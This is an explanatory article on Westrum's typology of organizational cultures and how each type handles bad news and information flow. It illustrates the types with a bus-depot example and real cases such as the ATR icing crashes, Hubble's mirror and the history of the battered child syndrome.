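# Westrum's typology of pathological, bureaucratic and generative organizations

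## Where the typology came from and what the three types are

Westrum's typology classifies organizations by how people in them handle information, and in particular by what they do with bad news. The American sociologist Ron Westrum first presented it in 1988 and gave it its best-known form in a 2004 paper for a medical journal. It has three types. People in a pathological organization are preoccupied with personal power: they hoard information or use it as a weapon, and they punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic organization the preoccupation is with rules and departmental territory, so information follows set channels and bad news often meets with neglect. In a generative organization it is with the mission. Information goes to whoever needs it, and managers train people to bring bad news. (The word has no connection with generative AI.)

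Westrum classified organizations by how they handle information because failures in its flow play a part in many major accidents, and because he thought the way people treat information is a good guide to the rest of an organization's culture.

### From a dissertation to three types

Westrum studied at Harvard, took a doctorate in sociology at the University of Chicago in 1972, and then taught at Eastern Michigan University for 52 years. His dissertation was about communication in organizations. Adrian Peryer, a meeting facilitator who records conversations with Westrum about his work, reports that it opened by forecasting that new technology would, within two decades, change how organizations communicate. Westrum argued that faster transfer of information would raise the tempo of work and the pressure on the people doing it, at a time when many people expected technology to reduce their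 workload.

In Peryer's summary, the concern is still with speed and volume. Westrum took up the question of who tells what to whom in his later research on "hidden events", which are events that institutions fail to register. One example is child abuse, which some radiologists noticed early but had little power to act on.

Westrum (2022) describes the next steps in *Generative Organization*, a conference talk. He names medical teams that did far better than their peers, and the naval laboratory at China Lake in the Mojave Desert, whose engineers built the Sidewinder missile although the Navy had told them only to test guided missiles. He also names airline cockpits. On a sabbatical in Edinburgh, he read research on crashes caused by crews and learned that in many of them the captain had not listened to the co-pilot. Later, while visiting Bell Telephone or one of its successors, he began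 to wonder whether anyone could measure an organization's ability to use the information it already has. The talk mixes the typology's sources with later illustrations, so it is only a rough guide to dates. One of its main examples, the destroyer USS Benfold, won its trophy for battle readiness in 1999, eleven years after the typology appeared.

In an interview with Hastie in *Information Flow*, Peryer says that Westrum began with two types, a generative culture of engineers who build things and a bureaucratic one, and recognized the pathological type while sitting in a large engineering company. Westrum also says in his own talk that the pathological type came third. He says he first heard such a place described by a student whose father felt sick every day on the drive to his job at a General Motors body plant.

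### The 1988 version and what changed

Westrum set out all three types in October 1988, at a World Bank workshop on safety and risk in complex organizations. *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989) summarizes his paper. The types then described three levels of how well an organization thinks, and the middle one was called "calculative" instead of "bureaucratic". Pathological organizations do things such as actively getting around laws and regulations under economic pressure. Calculative organizations try to do a good job according to the rules. Generative organizations show a high degree of leadership and creativity.

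Westrum also described a scale of responses to a hazard, from denial at the bottom through repair to reform at the top. In denial, managers punish or dismiss the person who saw the problem (suppression), or keep the person but deny the observation (encapsulation). In repair, they admit the observation but play down its importance (public relations), or fix the problem locally without addressing its wider implications (local fix). In reform, people act everywhere the problem might exist or reorganize the way the system works. By 2004 Westrum was calling these top two steps "global fix" and "inquiry" and had linked the scale to the types. Suppression is characteristic of the pathological type, global fixes and inquiry are characteristic of the generative type, and bureaucracies prefer the steps in between.

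According to Geraghty, in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, the calculative type was renamed bureaucratic because people in organizations understood that word better. More importantly, the descriptions of the types also changed. Rasmussen and Batstone mention rules in connection with the calculative type but do not mention departments defending their territory, which became central to the bureaucratic type. The pathological type changed more. In 1988 the example was evasion of the law under economic pressure, while in 2004 the defining trait was a preoccupation with personal power, needs and glory. A company that cuts legal corners to survive, but whose staff speak freely to one another and to their managers, fits the 1988 description but does not obviously fit the 2004 one.

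The new name was in use by 1997, when the psychologist James Reason, who had also given a paper at the 1988 workshop, included the typology in his book on organizational accidents. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, links the three types to the idea of safety culture. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. Since airlines fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews, Reason concluded that safety culture probably accounts for most of the difference, though he grants that national and company resources play some part. He reached this conclusion by elimination and had not measured the airlines' cultures and compared them with their accident records. In 2004 Westrum named the US Air Line Pilots Association among the users who had found the typology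 easy to apply.

### Culture and information flow

In his 2004 paper, Westrum defines culture as an organization's pattern of response to the problems and opportunities it meets, and compares it to an individual's personality. He illustrates this with a finding by the political scientist Robert Putnam, who compared Italy's new regional governments. The regions that passed their budgets on time were mostly those that answered their mail promptly. A more common definition, quoted by Reason, starts from shared values and beliefs that combine with an organization's structures to produce norms of behaviour, whereas Westrum's starts from the behaviour itself. An outsider can therefore learn something about a culture by watching what people do when trouble comes, without first finding out what they believe.

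Information flow means getting information from the people in an organization who have it to those who need it. In *Getting information flow*, a talk to a Canadian transport safety meeting, Westrum (2016) lists four marks of a good flow: the information answers a need of the receiver, is timely, comes in a form the receiver can easily digest, and has its "bill of lading" intact. In shipping, a bill of lading is the document that travels with a cargo and states what it is. Most later versions of the list, including Westrum's own, drop the fourth mark.

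The list does not include the quantity of information. A four-hundred-page report that reaches a manager the night before a decision contains a great deal of information but fails on at least two of the listed points. Most of Westrum's examples involve information that was never passed on. Technicians building the Hubble space telescope made changes without clearing them with the engineers, and the telescope went into orbit unable to produce a clear image. After an ATR-42 airliner crashed in Italy, the accident report left the cause unclear, although the manufacturer knew of an instability in the aircraft. In October 1994 an ATR-72 had the same problem and crashed at Roselawn, Indiana.

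### The table, row by row

The 2004 paper summarizes the typology in a seven-row table. The wording here follows DORA's guide *Generative organizational culture*. DORA is a research programme, now at Google, that surveys software professionals about their practices, culture and results. The labels in the left-hand column are added for convenience.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
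| Orientation | Power oriented | Rule oriented | Performance oriented |
| Cooperation | Low cooperation | Modest cooperation | High cooperation |
| Messengers | Messengers punished | Messengers neglected | Messengers trained |
| Responsibilities | Responsibilities shirked | Narrow responsibilities | Risks are shared |
| Bridging | Bridging discouraged | Bridging tolerated | Bridging encouraged |
| Failure | Failure leads to scapegoating | Failure leads to justice | Failure leads to inquiry |
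| Novelty | Novelty crushed | Novelty leads to problems | Novelty implemented |

An imaginary bus depot can illustrate all of them.

Orientation is what the staff believe their managers care about. Drivers at a power-oriented depot learn to make the manager look good, and IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* adds that people there also distort information to make themselves look good. Drivers at a rule-oriented depot learn that a correct logbook matters most, while those at a performance-oriented depot learn to focus on getting passengers there safely and on time. The other six rows are supposed to follow from this one through leaders' rewards and punishments.

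The three types differ in how people cooperate, for example when two buses break down on the same morning. In a pathological depot, supervisors distrust one another and hide their spare vehicles. In a bureaucratic depot, they lend a spare once someone has signed the right form. In a generative depot, they have already pooled the spares.

A messenger is anyone who reports a problem, a failure or a doubt to people with the power to act on it. If a driver reports that the brakes on one bus feel soft, in the pathological depot that driver gets the worst shifts next month. In the bureaucratic depot the report goes into a tray and nobody replies. In the generative depot messengers are trained, not just tolerated, so drivers have been taught what failing brakes feel like and whom to call. Westrum's real example of a punished messenger is the chief actuary of Medicare, the American public health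 insurance programme. In 2003 his superior threatened to fire him if he disclosed his budget estimates, which the administration disliked. For the opposite case, Westrum (2021), in *Information Flow Cultures*, describes a Redstone rocket that went off course and crashed. Analysis had found no cause and the team was facing a complete redesign when an engineer told the project's head, Wernher von Braun, that he had touched a circuit with a screwdriver and drawn a spark. That proved to be the cause, and von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne.

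The three types differ in how people treat responsibility. Suppose there is oil on a depot floor. In a pathological organization, everyone steps around it. In a bureaucratic one, everyone leaves it for the cleaner, who starts at six. In a generative one, people share the risk, so whoever sees the oil first puts down sand.

Bridging means contact between groups that are separate on the organization chart, such as a driver going to the workshop to describe a noise to the mechanic. A manager can forbid this, tolerate it or arrange for it to happen every week. Westrum's most serious example is the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. In his account, the New York police knew that the north tower was about to fall, but the warning did not reach the firefighters inside through the standard channels.

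When a bus scrapes a gatepost, an organization can respond with scapegoating, justice or inquiry. Scapegoating means blaming a driver, who may be chosen with little regard for the facts. Justice is better, since it means holding a fair hearing to establish who broke which rule and setting a proportionate penalty, but it leaves the gate as it was. Inquiry means finding out why buses scrape that post, perhaps because a new model is wider. Westrum's example of inquiry is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts, where in 1999 a urologist noticed that two patients with prostate cancer had had negative biopsies. The hospital audited 279 biopsies and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It then announced an outside audit of some 6,000 more, informed the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

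An example of novelty, the last row, is a driver's suggestion that one route would run faster in the other direction. A pathological manager takes the suggestion as a challenge and rejects it. In a bureaucratic depot, it raises questions about timetables, budgets and who should decide, and the driver may well lose interest before they are answered. A generative depot tries the idea and changes the route if it works.

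Copies of the table differ. Westrum says that pathological organizations shoot their messengers, and Geraghty's copy keeps "shot" where DORA has "punished". Kim (2021), a software author who has interviewed Westrum at length, gives a version with a row for information, which is hidden in the pathological type, possibly ignored in the bureaucratic, and actively sought in the generative. In that version, the pathological response to failure is to cover it up rather than to find a scapegoat. Because a scapegoat is useful only once the failure is known, someone looking for signs of the pathological type would look for public blame under one wording and silence under the other.

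### What Westrum claimed in 2004

In the paper, Westrum mainly argues that an organization's culture helps to predict its safety, and that its style of information flow can predict how its people will respond to signs of trouble. He writes that generative organizations are probably safer, more creative and more harmonious than the other two types. He treats the bureaucratic type as something like a default, in the middle of a normal distribution with the other two at the extremes.

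Westrum says the typology covers only part of culture and leaves out training, structure and styles of problem solving. Its link to performance is statistical, so a single counterexample does not refute it. He accepts that many effective organizations are not generative and succeed through a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader. He also notes that good information flow helps people reach whatever goals they have, and safety may not be their first priority. He asks whether surveys can measure culture or whether observers must infer it from behaviour, but sets the question aside.

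Westrum acknowledged that the evidence for his typology was thin. He had many case studies but found few systematic tests. Some studies in medicine linked the three cultures to outcomes, and others did not. Case studies chosen because they fit the typology cannot show how often it would fail. Westrum himself asked whether it does more than relabel events already understood, and his answer rested largely on one comparison of hospital units, which its author had not designed as a test of the typology.

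The typology reached software through the State of DevOps reports. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim drew on it in writing those reports between 2013 and 2019, and turned its rows into survey questions. It is also relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their employees are often best placed to notice a dangerous fault early, and much then depends on whether anyone with the power to act hears about it.

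## How leaders' priorities are said to shape information flow

In Westrum's theory, the three types differ because their leaders care about different things. According to his 2004 paper, leaders attend to some matters more than others and reward and punish people accordingly. Their staff come to care about the same matters, which affects how they use information and, in turn, how well the organization performs.

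If the manager of a bus depot starts every Monday meeting by asking which buses developed faults last week, and thanks the drivers who reported them, drivers will conclude that faults matter. If the manager instead starts by reading out the names of drivers whose logbooks were late, they will conclude that logbooks matter. The manager doesn't have to announce a policy in either case. Good shifts, promotions and money go to people who share the manager's priorities, and the others are passed over. Westrum thinks that most long-serving employees read such signs by instinct, and that anyone who can't will soon suffer for it.

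Staff then handle information to suit those priorities. Westrum illustrates the use of information as a weapon with Robert Daley's novel *Man with a Gun*, which opens with a meeting at New York police headquarters. The meeting is officially meant to solve problems with patrols, but its real purpose is to embarrass the chief of patrol into resigning. People keep to the standard channels when leaders put rules first, even if those channels are too slow for a crisis. If leaders put the mission first, staff will cross departmental lines or use a back channel.

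The final link, from information flow to performance, is the least certain. Westrum expects it because the conditions that help information to flow also tend to favour cooperation, creativity and safety. If so, the link may come partly from a shared cause, such as trust between staff and managers. A manager who only bought a better reporting system might then see little improvement. Westrum calls the connection between leaders' preferences and the handling of information a hypothesis, though one based on considerable observation.

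### Alignment, awareness and empowerment

Westrum places three variables between culture and performance. Alignment concerns what people identify with, awareness is how much they understand of the larger situation, and empowerment is how free they feel to think, speak up and act.

People in a generative organization align with the mission. They feel the result is theirs and try harder to get it right. In a bureaucratic organization, they align with their department and fight for its interests, whatever the effect on the mission. In a pathological organization, they align with a person or a clique. Westrum cites the quarrel between the researchers Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier over the nature of AIDS as a case where personal needs got in the way of solving a serious problem.

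Awareness is highest in generative organizations, because managers there try to tell people about everything that affects their work. In pathological organizations, people mainly watch for how news affects the struggle for power. In bureaucratic organizations, they see little beyond their own function. Westrum gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. In his account, technicians improvised with a critical measuring rod without realizing that they were causing a multi-billion-dollar problem.

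NASA launched the telescope in April 1990 and soon discovered that its main mirror had the wrong shape. According to Su's *How Hubble Space Telescope failed* (2016), the cause was a mistake in assembling the reflective null corrector, the instrument the makers used to test the mirror's surface. Astronomy's *Techno-turkey* dates the error to 1981, so it went undetected for about nine years. In his 2016 talk, Westrum put the cost of the repair at about $3 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a report in The Harvard Crimson at the time that the whole telescope had cost $1.5 billion.

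NASA's investigators looked beyond the technicians. According to their *HST Failure report*, engineers and scientists qualified to analyse the test data did not do so in enough detail, and competitive, organizational, cost and schedule pressures helped to keep some test information from qualified reviewers. This supports Westrum's theory better than his own account does. Technicians who do not understand the wider project could be found almost anywhere, but the theory predicts that managers' priorities will affect the flow of information, as they do when pressure over cost and schedule keeps test results from the people able to interpret them.

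Empowerment matters because people tend to stop thinking about problems they cannot do anything about. Westrum's examples include the radiologists who noticed signs of child abuse and the managers of the space shuttle Columbia, who made few efforts to get photographs of possible damage because they believed they could not repair it. Generative organizations encourage people to speak up and think beyond their own jobs, while people in bureaucratic ones may not think beyond their own department. The 2004 paper does not describe empowerment in the pathological type, though presumably people there act freely only when it suits whoever is in charge.

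In the 2016 talk, Westrum describes a messenger whose organization gave him little help. Colonel Jack Broughton commanded a squadron of F-106 fighters, whose ejection seat had killed 13 pilots. By Westrum's account, Broughton had to risk his job to get the seat changed, telling a three-star general that he would not fly the aircraft unless the general took personal responsibility for the next death. The general gave in. An organization that depends on such courage will presumably miss reports from people who have less of it.

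Westrum has revised the list of variables more than once. In the same talk he said that people will report faint signals of trouble only if they feel aligned with the organization's management, have or can get the expert knowledge to judge whether something is wrong, and feel empowered to speak. Expert knowledge has replaced awareness, and alignment is now with management, whereas in 2004 people in a generative organization identified with its mission. This matters because staff who are devoted to a powerful boss are aligned with management but may still keep bad news from him.

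Westrum's 2014 paper gives another three mechanisms by which culture helps people process information. IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Technology Organizations* (2021), an extract from a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, lists them as trust, mission and a level playing field. People in a generative culture trust each other more, across the organization and up and down the hierarchy. The emphasis on the mission helps them put aside personal and departmental concerns. Rank counts for less on a level playing field, so a junior employee's doubt is more likely to be heard. Mission and the level playing field correspond roughly to alignment and empowerment in the 2004 version, but the 2014 list adds trust and omits awareness, so anyone testing the theory would have to choose between the two versions.

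### Six responses to an anomaly

An anomaly is a sign that something may be wrong, before anyone knows what it means. It may point to a latent pathogen, James Reason's term for a hidden fault in a system that can later contribute to an accident. Westrum's scale of six responses describes what managers do when someone notices an anomaly. The table applies the scale to the driver's report that the brakes on one bus feel soft.

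| Response | What happens at the bus depot | Type it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The manager punishes the driver for reporting the fault | Pathological |
| Encapsulation | The driver keeps the job, but the manager denies that there is a fault and the report goes no further | Bureaucratic |
| Public relations | The manager admits that the brakes feel soft and tells everyone that it is nothing to worry about | Bureaucratic |
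| Local fix | A mechanic repairs the brakes on that bus | Bureaucratic |
| Global fix | Mechanics check the brakes on every bus of the same model | Generative |
| Inquiry | The company finds out why the brakes wore early and changes how it buys and inspects parts | Generative |

Westrum offers these pairings as tendencies. If they hold, pathological organizations will conceal their latent pathogens and generative ones will find and repair more of them. His own cases are often harder to place on the scale than the table suggests.

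The threat to fire the Medicare actuary is a fairly clear case of suppression. His budget estimates had already disturbed the administration, so the people in charge knew the bad news, and his superior wanted to stop it from going any further. Leaders can be well informed and still do what Westrum calls pathological if they keep information from others who need it.

#### The ATR crashes

Westrum illustrates encapsulation with two air crashes, but his 2004 paper gets two details wrong. It says that one ATR 72 crashed in Italy and another at Roselawn, Illinois. The aircraft in Italy was the smaller ATR 42, and Roselawn is in Indiana. Westrum had both details right in 2016. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident ATR 42-312 I-ATRH, Thursday 15 October 1987* records that the ATR 42 took off from Milan, went out of control in icing conditions and hit a mountain near Conca di Crezzo, killing all 37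 people on board. The ATR 72 crashed at Roselawn on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board, according to *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The mistake about the model does little to weaken his argument, since the FAA calls the two basically the same airplane, the ATR 72 being longer and heavier.

He argues that investigators, under heavy pressure from the French aviation industry, worded their report on the Italian crash to avoid blaming anyone, and that no worldwide alert followed. In 2016 he added that the manufacturer knew of the instability and decided to keep it out of an accident report. The American records support a weaker accusation.

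At Roselawn a ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the deicing boots, the inflatable rubber strips that crack ice off the front edge. The ridge disturbed the air over the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make an aircraft roll, and they suddenly moved without a command from the pilots. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, identified five earlier incidents between December 1988 and January 1994 in which an ATR 42 had rolled in weather consistent with freezing drizzle or freezing rain. All five crews regained control. These incidents, the warnings that mattered most to the American investigators, all came after the Italian crash.

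After the first of these incidents, at Mosinee in Wisconsin, ATR concluded that ice beyond the boots had probably affected the ailerons. It sent operators a message about freezing rain in 1989, added small fins called vortex generators to the wings of the ATR 42, and in 1992 distributed a brochure on flying in bad weather. But in the message it also told operators that neither the aircraft nor the operating procedures needed to change, and it never put what it knew about the ailerons explicitly into its flight manuals or pilot training. The NTSB ruled on the cause of the Mosinee incident in 1990 but did not receive ATR's analysis until after Roselawn. On Westrum's scale, ATR's response looks more like a mixture of public relations and local fixes than encapsulation.

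The parties also disagreed about how much ATR could have foreseen. The NTSB (1996) listed ATR's failure to disclose fully what it knew as part of the probable cause. The French aviation authority and ATR petitioned the board to reconsider, arguing that the earlier incidents were ordinary stalls and gave no warning of what happened at Roselawn. The FAA supported the French authority. In its *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002), the NTSB removed the failure to disclose from the probable cause and listed ATR's inadequate response to the earlier incidents as a contributing factor. It accepted that the aircraft's development had not revealed the special case of Roselawn, but held that the earlier incidents should have led ATR to do more research and update its manuals and training.

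Much of the information in this case failed to pass from one organization to another. ATR said that it had given all five of its analyses to the French authorities, while FAA staff testified that they had not received them and had expected ATR and the French to send them. A theory about the priorities of an organization's leaders does not easily explain a gap like this, since information could have flowed well within each organization.

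The global fix came after the Roselawn crash, which killed 68 people. The FAA required larger deicing boots on the ATR 42 and 72, asked manufacturers and other regulators to check similar aircraft, and issued directives covering 27 models. In 2015 it changed its certification rules to deal with large freezing droplets. This work was thorough, but a government regulator did it through committees and rules, after a disaster. A global fix is therefore weak evidence of a generative culture when a disaster has already forced people to act.

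#### Canadian blood and Sturdy Memorial Hospital

Westrum treats Canada's response to contaminated blood as bureaucratic. In the early 1980s some people suspected that the national blood supply carried HIV and hepatitis. Drawing on the Krever Report into the affair, he writes that the authorities played down doubts, silenced critics, responded slowly and misled the public. Haemophiliacs heard that the blood products they depended on were safe while epidemiologists were discussing whether this was true. Possibly contaminated supplies kept going out after heat-treated ones became available. By Westrum's account, more than 1,000 people died from transfusions as a result and an even larger number of haemophiliacs were infected with HIV, although Canada had had a full year to study what went wrong in the United States.

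Westrum describes the authorities' behaviour as encapsulation, public relations and local fixes. Yet silencing critics sounds like suppression, which marks the pathological type on his scale. Either the same organization can respond in both ways, or Westrum chose the label partly because of what he already thought of the institutions. Either way, it is harder to infer a type from a single response.

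Sturdy Memorial Hospital is the example of inquiry. When its first audit found errors in about 7 per cent of the biopsies, the hospital widened the audit rather than only correcting those errors. It also wrote to its patients and kept its staff informed throughout. It later reported that the episode had not measurably harmed its workload or finances. This is the hospital's own assessment of a case Westrum calls unusual, so it is weak evidence that openness generally benefits organizations. The case could also count as a global fix, because the hospital looked everywhere the error might have occurred. However, Westrum does not explain why two pathologists had made so many mistakes or what the hospital changed to prevent more.

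### How a culture changes

If leaders' priorities create a culture, a new leader should be able to change it. Westrum's best case is the destroyer USS Benfold, whose captain, Michael Abrashoff, got sailors to learn one another's jobs and encouraged them to take part in running the ship and to suggest improvements. The culture changed within a few months. The Benfold became the most battle-ready ship in the Pacific Fleet, ran economically, and was the posting sailors most wanted. The response to a dangerous fuel leak on board was to suggest fixing the same problem across the whole squadron, which some of the other captains thought unnecessary. Westrum relies heavily for this story on Abrashoff's own book, which is not a neutral source.

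Westrum's example of change in the other direction is Fairchild Air Force Base. Arthur Holland, a B-52 pilot there, routinely broke the regulations and put his aircraft and crew in extreme danger. His commanding officers admired him and imposed only mild penalties, and other pilots began to imitate him. Holland eventually crashed a B-52 and died. He did not command the base, so the case is about what his superiors tolerated, which fits the early part of Westrum's chain well. It has less to do with information. Westrum calls the environment pathological, but he describes reckless flying and does not say what happened to anyone who complained about it.

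In his 2021 talk, Westrum added the example of Boeing, where he thinks new leaders replaced a generative culture with a bureaucratic one after the merger with McDonnell Douglas.

A leader's influence also depends on what surrounds the unit. A ship at sea is fairly isolated, which may be why Abrashoff could work so quickly. At the other extreme, the regional cultures that Putnam studied in Italy have lasted for centuries. Most hospital units are somewhere in between, and Westrum worries about how the rest of the hospital affects them. Neighbours may be hostile to a generative unit, as they were to the naval laboratory at China Lake, while a pathological unit may survive for years because it has political connections, wins grants or publishes a lot.

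Westrum's impression is that leaders matter most at the two extremes. He suggests that bureaucratic culture is often a compromise between competing interests, which is why he regards it as the default. Five department heads who want different things can usually agree on rules about who decides what, even if none of them cares much for rules. A leader's preoccupations therefore explain the pathological and generative types better than they explain the bureaucratic one, which Westrum expects to be the most common. He also distinguishes bureaucratic culture from bureaucracies themselves. Similarly, in the extract published by IT Revolution, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report working with teams in the US federal government that they would call generative and with startups that were clearly pathological.

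These three writers also propose changing a culture by changing what people do before trying to change how they think. They quote John Shook, who learned this approach while helping to transform a car plant in Fremont, California. On this view, a software team can improve its culture by adopting better working practices. Westrum's theory suggests that such practices would last only as long as the team's leaders reward people for following them.

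## Requisite imagination and problems nobody reports

Westrum's scale of responses to anomalies covers only those that someone reports. Some problems go unreported because the people who encounter them do not recognize them or assume that reporting them is somebody else's job. A manager who treats every messenger well can still miss these problems. Westrum thinks managers have to look for them, and he calls the ability to do so requisite imagination.

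### Hidden events

The idea grew out of Westrum's earlier work on hidden events. In a lecture abstract on the International UFO Congress' page *Ron Westrum*, he defines a hidden event as one that is widely experienced but seldom reported. His examples are meteorites in the eighteenth century, battered child syndrome in the twentieth, and UFOs today. In his 1978 paper *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, Westrum concluded that the public knew meteorites fell but did not understand them. Scientists could explain them, but first had to be persuaded that they fell.

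The battered child syndrome has more to do with organizations, since the people who saw the evidence worked in hospitals. The paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues introduced the term in 1962 for the condition of young children who had suffered serious physical abuse, generally from a parent or foster parent. Doctors had seen such children long before that. Crane (2015), in *The bones tell a story the child is too young*, reports that the French pathologist Ambroise Tardieu described 32 cases of abuse and neglect in 1860. Tardieu later wrote that his study had attracted no attention.

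X-rays gave doctors new evidence. In 1946 John Caffey, who ran the radiology department at the Babies Hospital in New York, described six infants with bleeding under the skull and several broken bones in their arms and legs. They had no bone disease that could explain the fractures, and nobody had reported an injury. Caffey concluded that the fractures came from injuries, but he did not accuse the parents. In 1953 his former trainee Fred Silverman reported three similar infants and warned that parents might not know about an injury, might be reluctant to admit it, or might have caused it deliberately. Two years later Paul Woolley and William Evans published a study of hospital records in Michigan. They found no consistent evidence that some infants' bones were much more fragile than others'. Infants who spent a week to several months away from home developed no new injuries, but even Woolley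 and Evans did not state outright that parents were violent.

Doctors later gave several reasons for the delay. The *British Medical Journal* said in 1969 that the thought of a parent causing such injuries was too repugnant to come readily to mind. Henry Silver, one of Kempe's co-authors, recalled that doctors learned to believe what parents told them. The 1962 article also mentioned that doctors were unfamiliar with how fractures heal and hesitated to involve the authorities.

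The radiologists' lack of power, which Westrum stresses, is only part of the explanation, because Caffey headed a department and published his findings. He was a messenger, as Tardieu had been, but his colleagues had no diagnosis that would let them recognize the same problem in their own patients.

Kempe's article gave them one. It reported a survey in which 71 hospitals counted 302 cases and 77 district attorneys counted 447, and it explained how X-rays of the whole skeleton could reveal repeated injury. Kempe said he chose a "jazzy title" to get physicians' attention. Fischer (2022) writes in *The sixtieth anniversary of the "Battered Child Syndrome"* that the article eventually changed how American physicians thought and worked. British surgeons published cases of their own the following year.

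In *Sense Reliability*, an interview with Coutu, the psychologist Karl Weick explains the change differently. He says doctors could not let themselves see child abuse until they knew what to do about it. By his account, this happened in Boulder, Colorado, in the 1960s, when paediatricians and radiologists added social workers to their teams and the social workers offered protective services. The history fits this only loosely. Kempe's medical school was in Denver, none of the article's five authors was a social worker, and in Britain doctors mostly turned to social workers after they had accepted the diagnosis. Weick may still be right that people notice a problem more readily when they have some way to deal with it. If so, a hospital that wants to hear about problems should tell its staff what will happen after they report one.

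### What requisite imagination means

Westrum developed the idea of requisite imagination in the early 1990s, using examples from engineering. Every large system has many serious problems early in its development. People in some organizations find these problems quickly and attack them, while people in others hide, avoid or only half-solve them. In his 2016 talk, Westrum said managers need to imagine how and why things might go wrong, and then probe deeply wherever trouble seems likely. His 2003 chapter with A. J. Adamski is subtitled "The fine art of anticipating what might go wrong".

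Suppose the bus depot takes over a route with a long, steep hill, and no driver reports any trouble with the brakes. A manager with requisite imagination would wonder what the hill does to brake pads and have a mechanic measure the pads on a few buses. Wondering alone is not enough, as the FAA had imagined a suicide hijacking before September 2001, but the attacks still took the country by surprise.

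Westrum's example of managers who failed to ask comes from a field study by professors at the US Army War College. The Army often required more hours of training than were available. Commanders could not change the requirements, so they chose which training to carry out and lied about the rest. Westrum says the top commanders did not know. They could have discovered the problem without anyone risking a report, because anyone could have added up the required hours and compared them with the hours available.

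A more disturbing example is Jimmy Savile, a British television star who abused hundreds of women and children. After his death, inquiries found that staff in hospitals and BBC studios had often known about his behaviour while senior managers had not. Westrum thinks nobody at the top wanted to hear about it. He adds that managers who don't want bad news don't know what problems they aren't hearing about.

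In the talk, Westrum says little about how managers should probe. In his interview with Hastie, Peryer suggests regular pauses of perhaps ten minutes in which colleagues say what they have noticed and whether anything makes them uneasy. After each of his sessions, he and a colleague record what went well and what would have made the session better.

Weick describes a more demanding version among workers at nuclear power plants. If they have to shut down the air supply system, they check all of it for valves and pipes that someone may have added since the plant's drawings were made. He contrasts them with the staff of Ford's recall office in the 1970s, who knew that the Pinto sometimes caught fire when another car hit it from behind at low speed. They saw no need for a recall because they could not find a "traceable cause". An organization that waits for an explanation before it acts will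 tend to ignore anomalies, because they appear before anyone can explain them.

### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

Information can stay hidden even when nobody is afraid or trying to conceal it. Westrum draws here on experiments by Garold Stasser, a social psychologist at Miami University in Ohio. Stasser gave the members of a group some information that they all shared and some that only one of them had, then asked the group to discuss a decision. The groups talked mostly about the shared information and tended not to mention the rest. In a "hidden profile", members can identify the best choice only by combining their separate pieces of information.

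Three supervisors at the depot might have to choose between two models of bus. All three know that model B is cheaper and quieter. One of them also knows that model A has better brakes, another that its doors jam less often, and the third that it starts more reliably in winter. If all these advantages matter equally, each supervisor knows of two advantages for B and one for A, and so prefers B. Together they know of three for A and two for B, so A is the better choice. If they discuss only what they all know, they will still unanimously choose B.

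This is likely. Suppose each supervisor has an even chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact known to all three has a 7 in 8 chance of coming up, because it goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out. A fact known to only one has a 1 in 2 chance, so the chance that all three advantages of model A come up is only 1 in 8. The supervisors also arrived with the same preference, so none has much reason to keep looking.

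Westrum extends the finding to whole organizations, which he says tend to focus on the well-known, the normal and the good news, and to leave aside the unusual and the problematic. This goes further than the experiments, because a fact that only one person knows can be good news, as the quality of model A's brakes is. The experiments also raise a difficulty for Westrum's theory. He recommends trust, a shared mission and a level playing field, but the three supervisors could have all of these and still buy model B. A procedure would help them, such as asking each person in turn for something the others may not know.

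### Ozone, Fukushima and the Black Hawks

Westrum's 2016 talk includes three cases in which a warning did not reach the people who needed it. He cites no sources for them in his slides, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence.

British scientists in Antarctica were the first to detect the hole in the ozone layer. Their ground instrument indicated that the ozone was getting thinner, but an ozone sensor on the American satellite Nimbus 7 seemed to show no change. According to Westrum, the British withheld their data for three years because they did not want to look stupid. The satellite was working properly, but a computer on the ground had been removing the low readings. Those readings must have survived in some form, because the Americans found the thinning when they rechecked.

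This resembles a hidden profile divided between two organizations. The British had the correct measurements, and the Americans could have confirmed them but did not know there was anything to confirm. Westrum's explanation for the delay is less certain. Scientists whose results contradict a purpose-built satellite have good reason to spend time checking them, and an outsider might struggle to tell whether a three-year delay came from checking or from embarrassment.

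In the Fukushima case, a tsunami flooded a Japanese nuclear power plant in March 2011. Westrum says that an expert, Kunihiko Shimazaki, had warned of a wave far higher than the seawall, but that official committees largely ignored him and edited his opinion out of their reports. In the talk, Westrum says that Shimazaki expected a wave perhaps double the height of the wall, but he also puts the wall at 17 feet and the expected wave at 50, which is nearly three times as high. He gives the height of the actual wave as 40 feet, so the wall was much too low on any of these figures.

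Shimazaki reported the problem clearly, so strictly speaking it was not one that nobody reported. He had already imagined what could go wrong, but the committees did not use what he told them.

The third case is closer to a true hidden event. In 1992 American helicopters and fighters had a near-miss over Iraq, which Westrum calls a dress rehearsal for an accident. It came to light one night in a bar that Army and Air Force personnel shared. Their talk was a kind of bridging, but nobody reported the near-miss, perhaps because it was not clear whose job that was. In 1994 American fighters shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

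The cases also provide a check on Westrum's three conditions for reporting faint signals: alignment with management, expert knowledge and empowerment. He worked them out after the head of a nuclear power plant asked him how managers could be sure of hearing such signals, and he did not know. The British scientists may have lacked confidence in their expertise. But Shimazaki had the expertise and did speak, and the people in the bar talked freely, though only to one another. Westrum's conditions all concern the person who sends the signal. The cases suggest at least two more, that someone has the job of receiving the signal and is willing to act on it.

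### Can anyone assess imagination before an accident?

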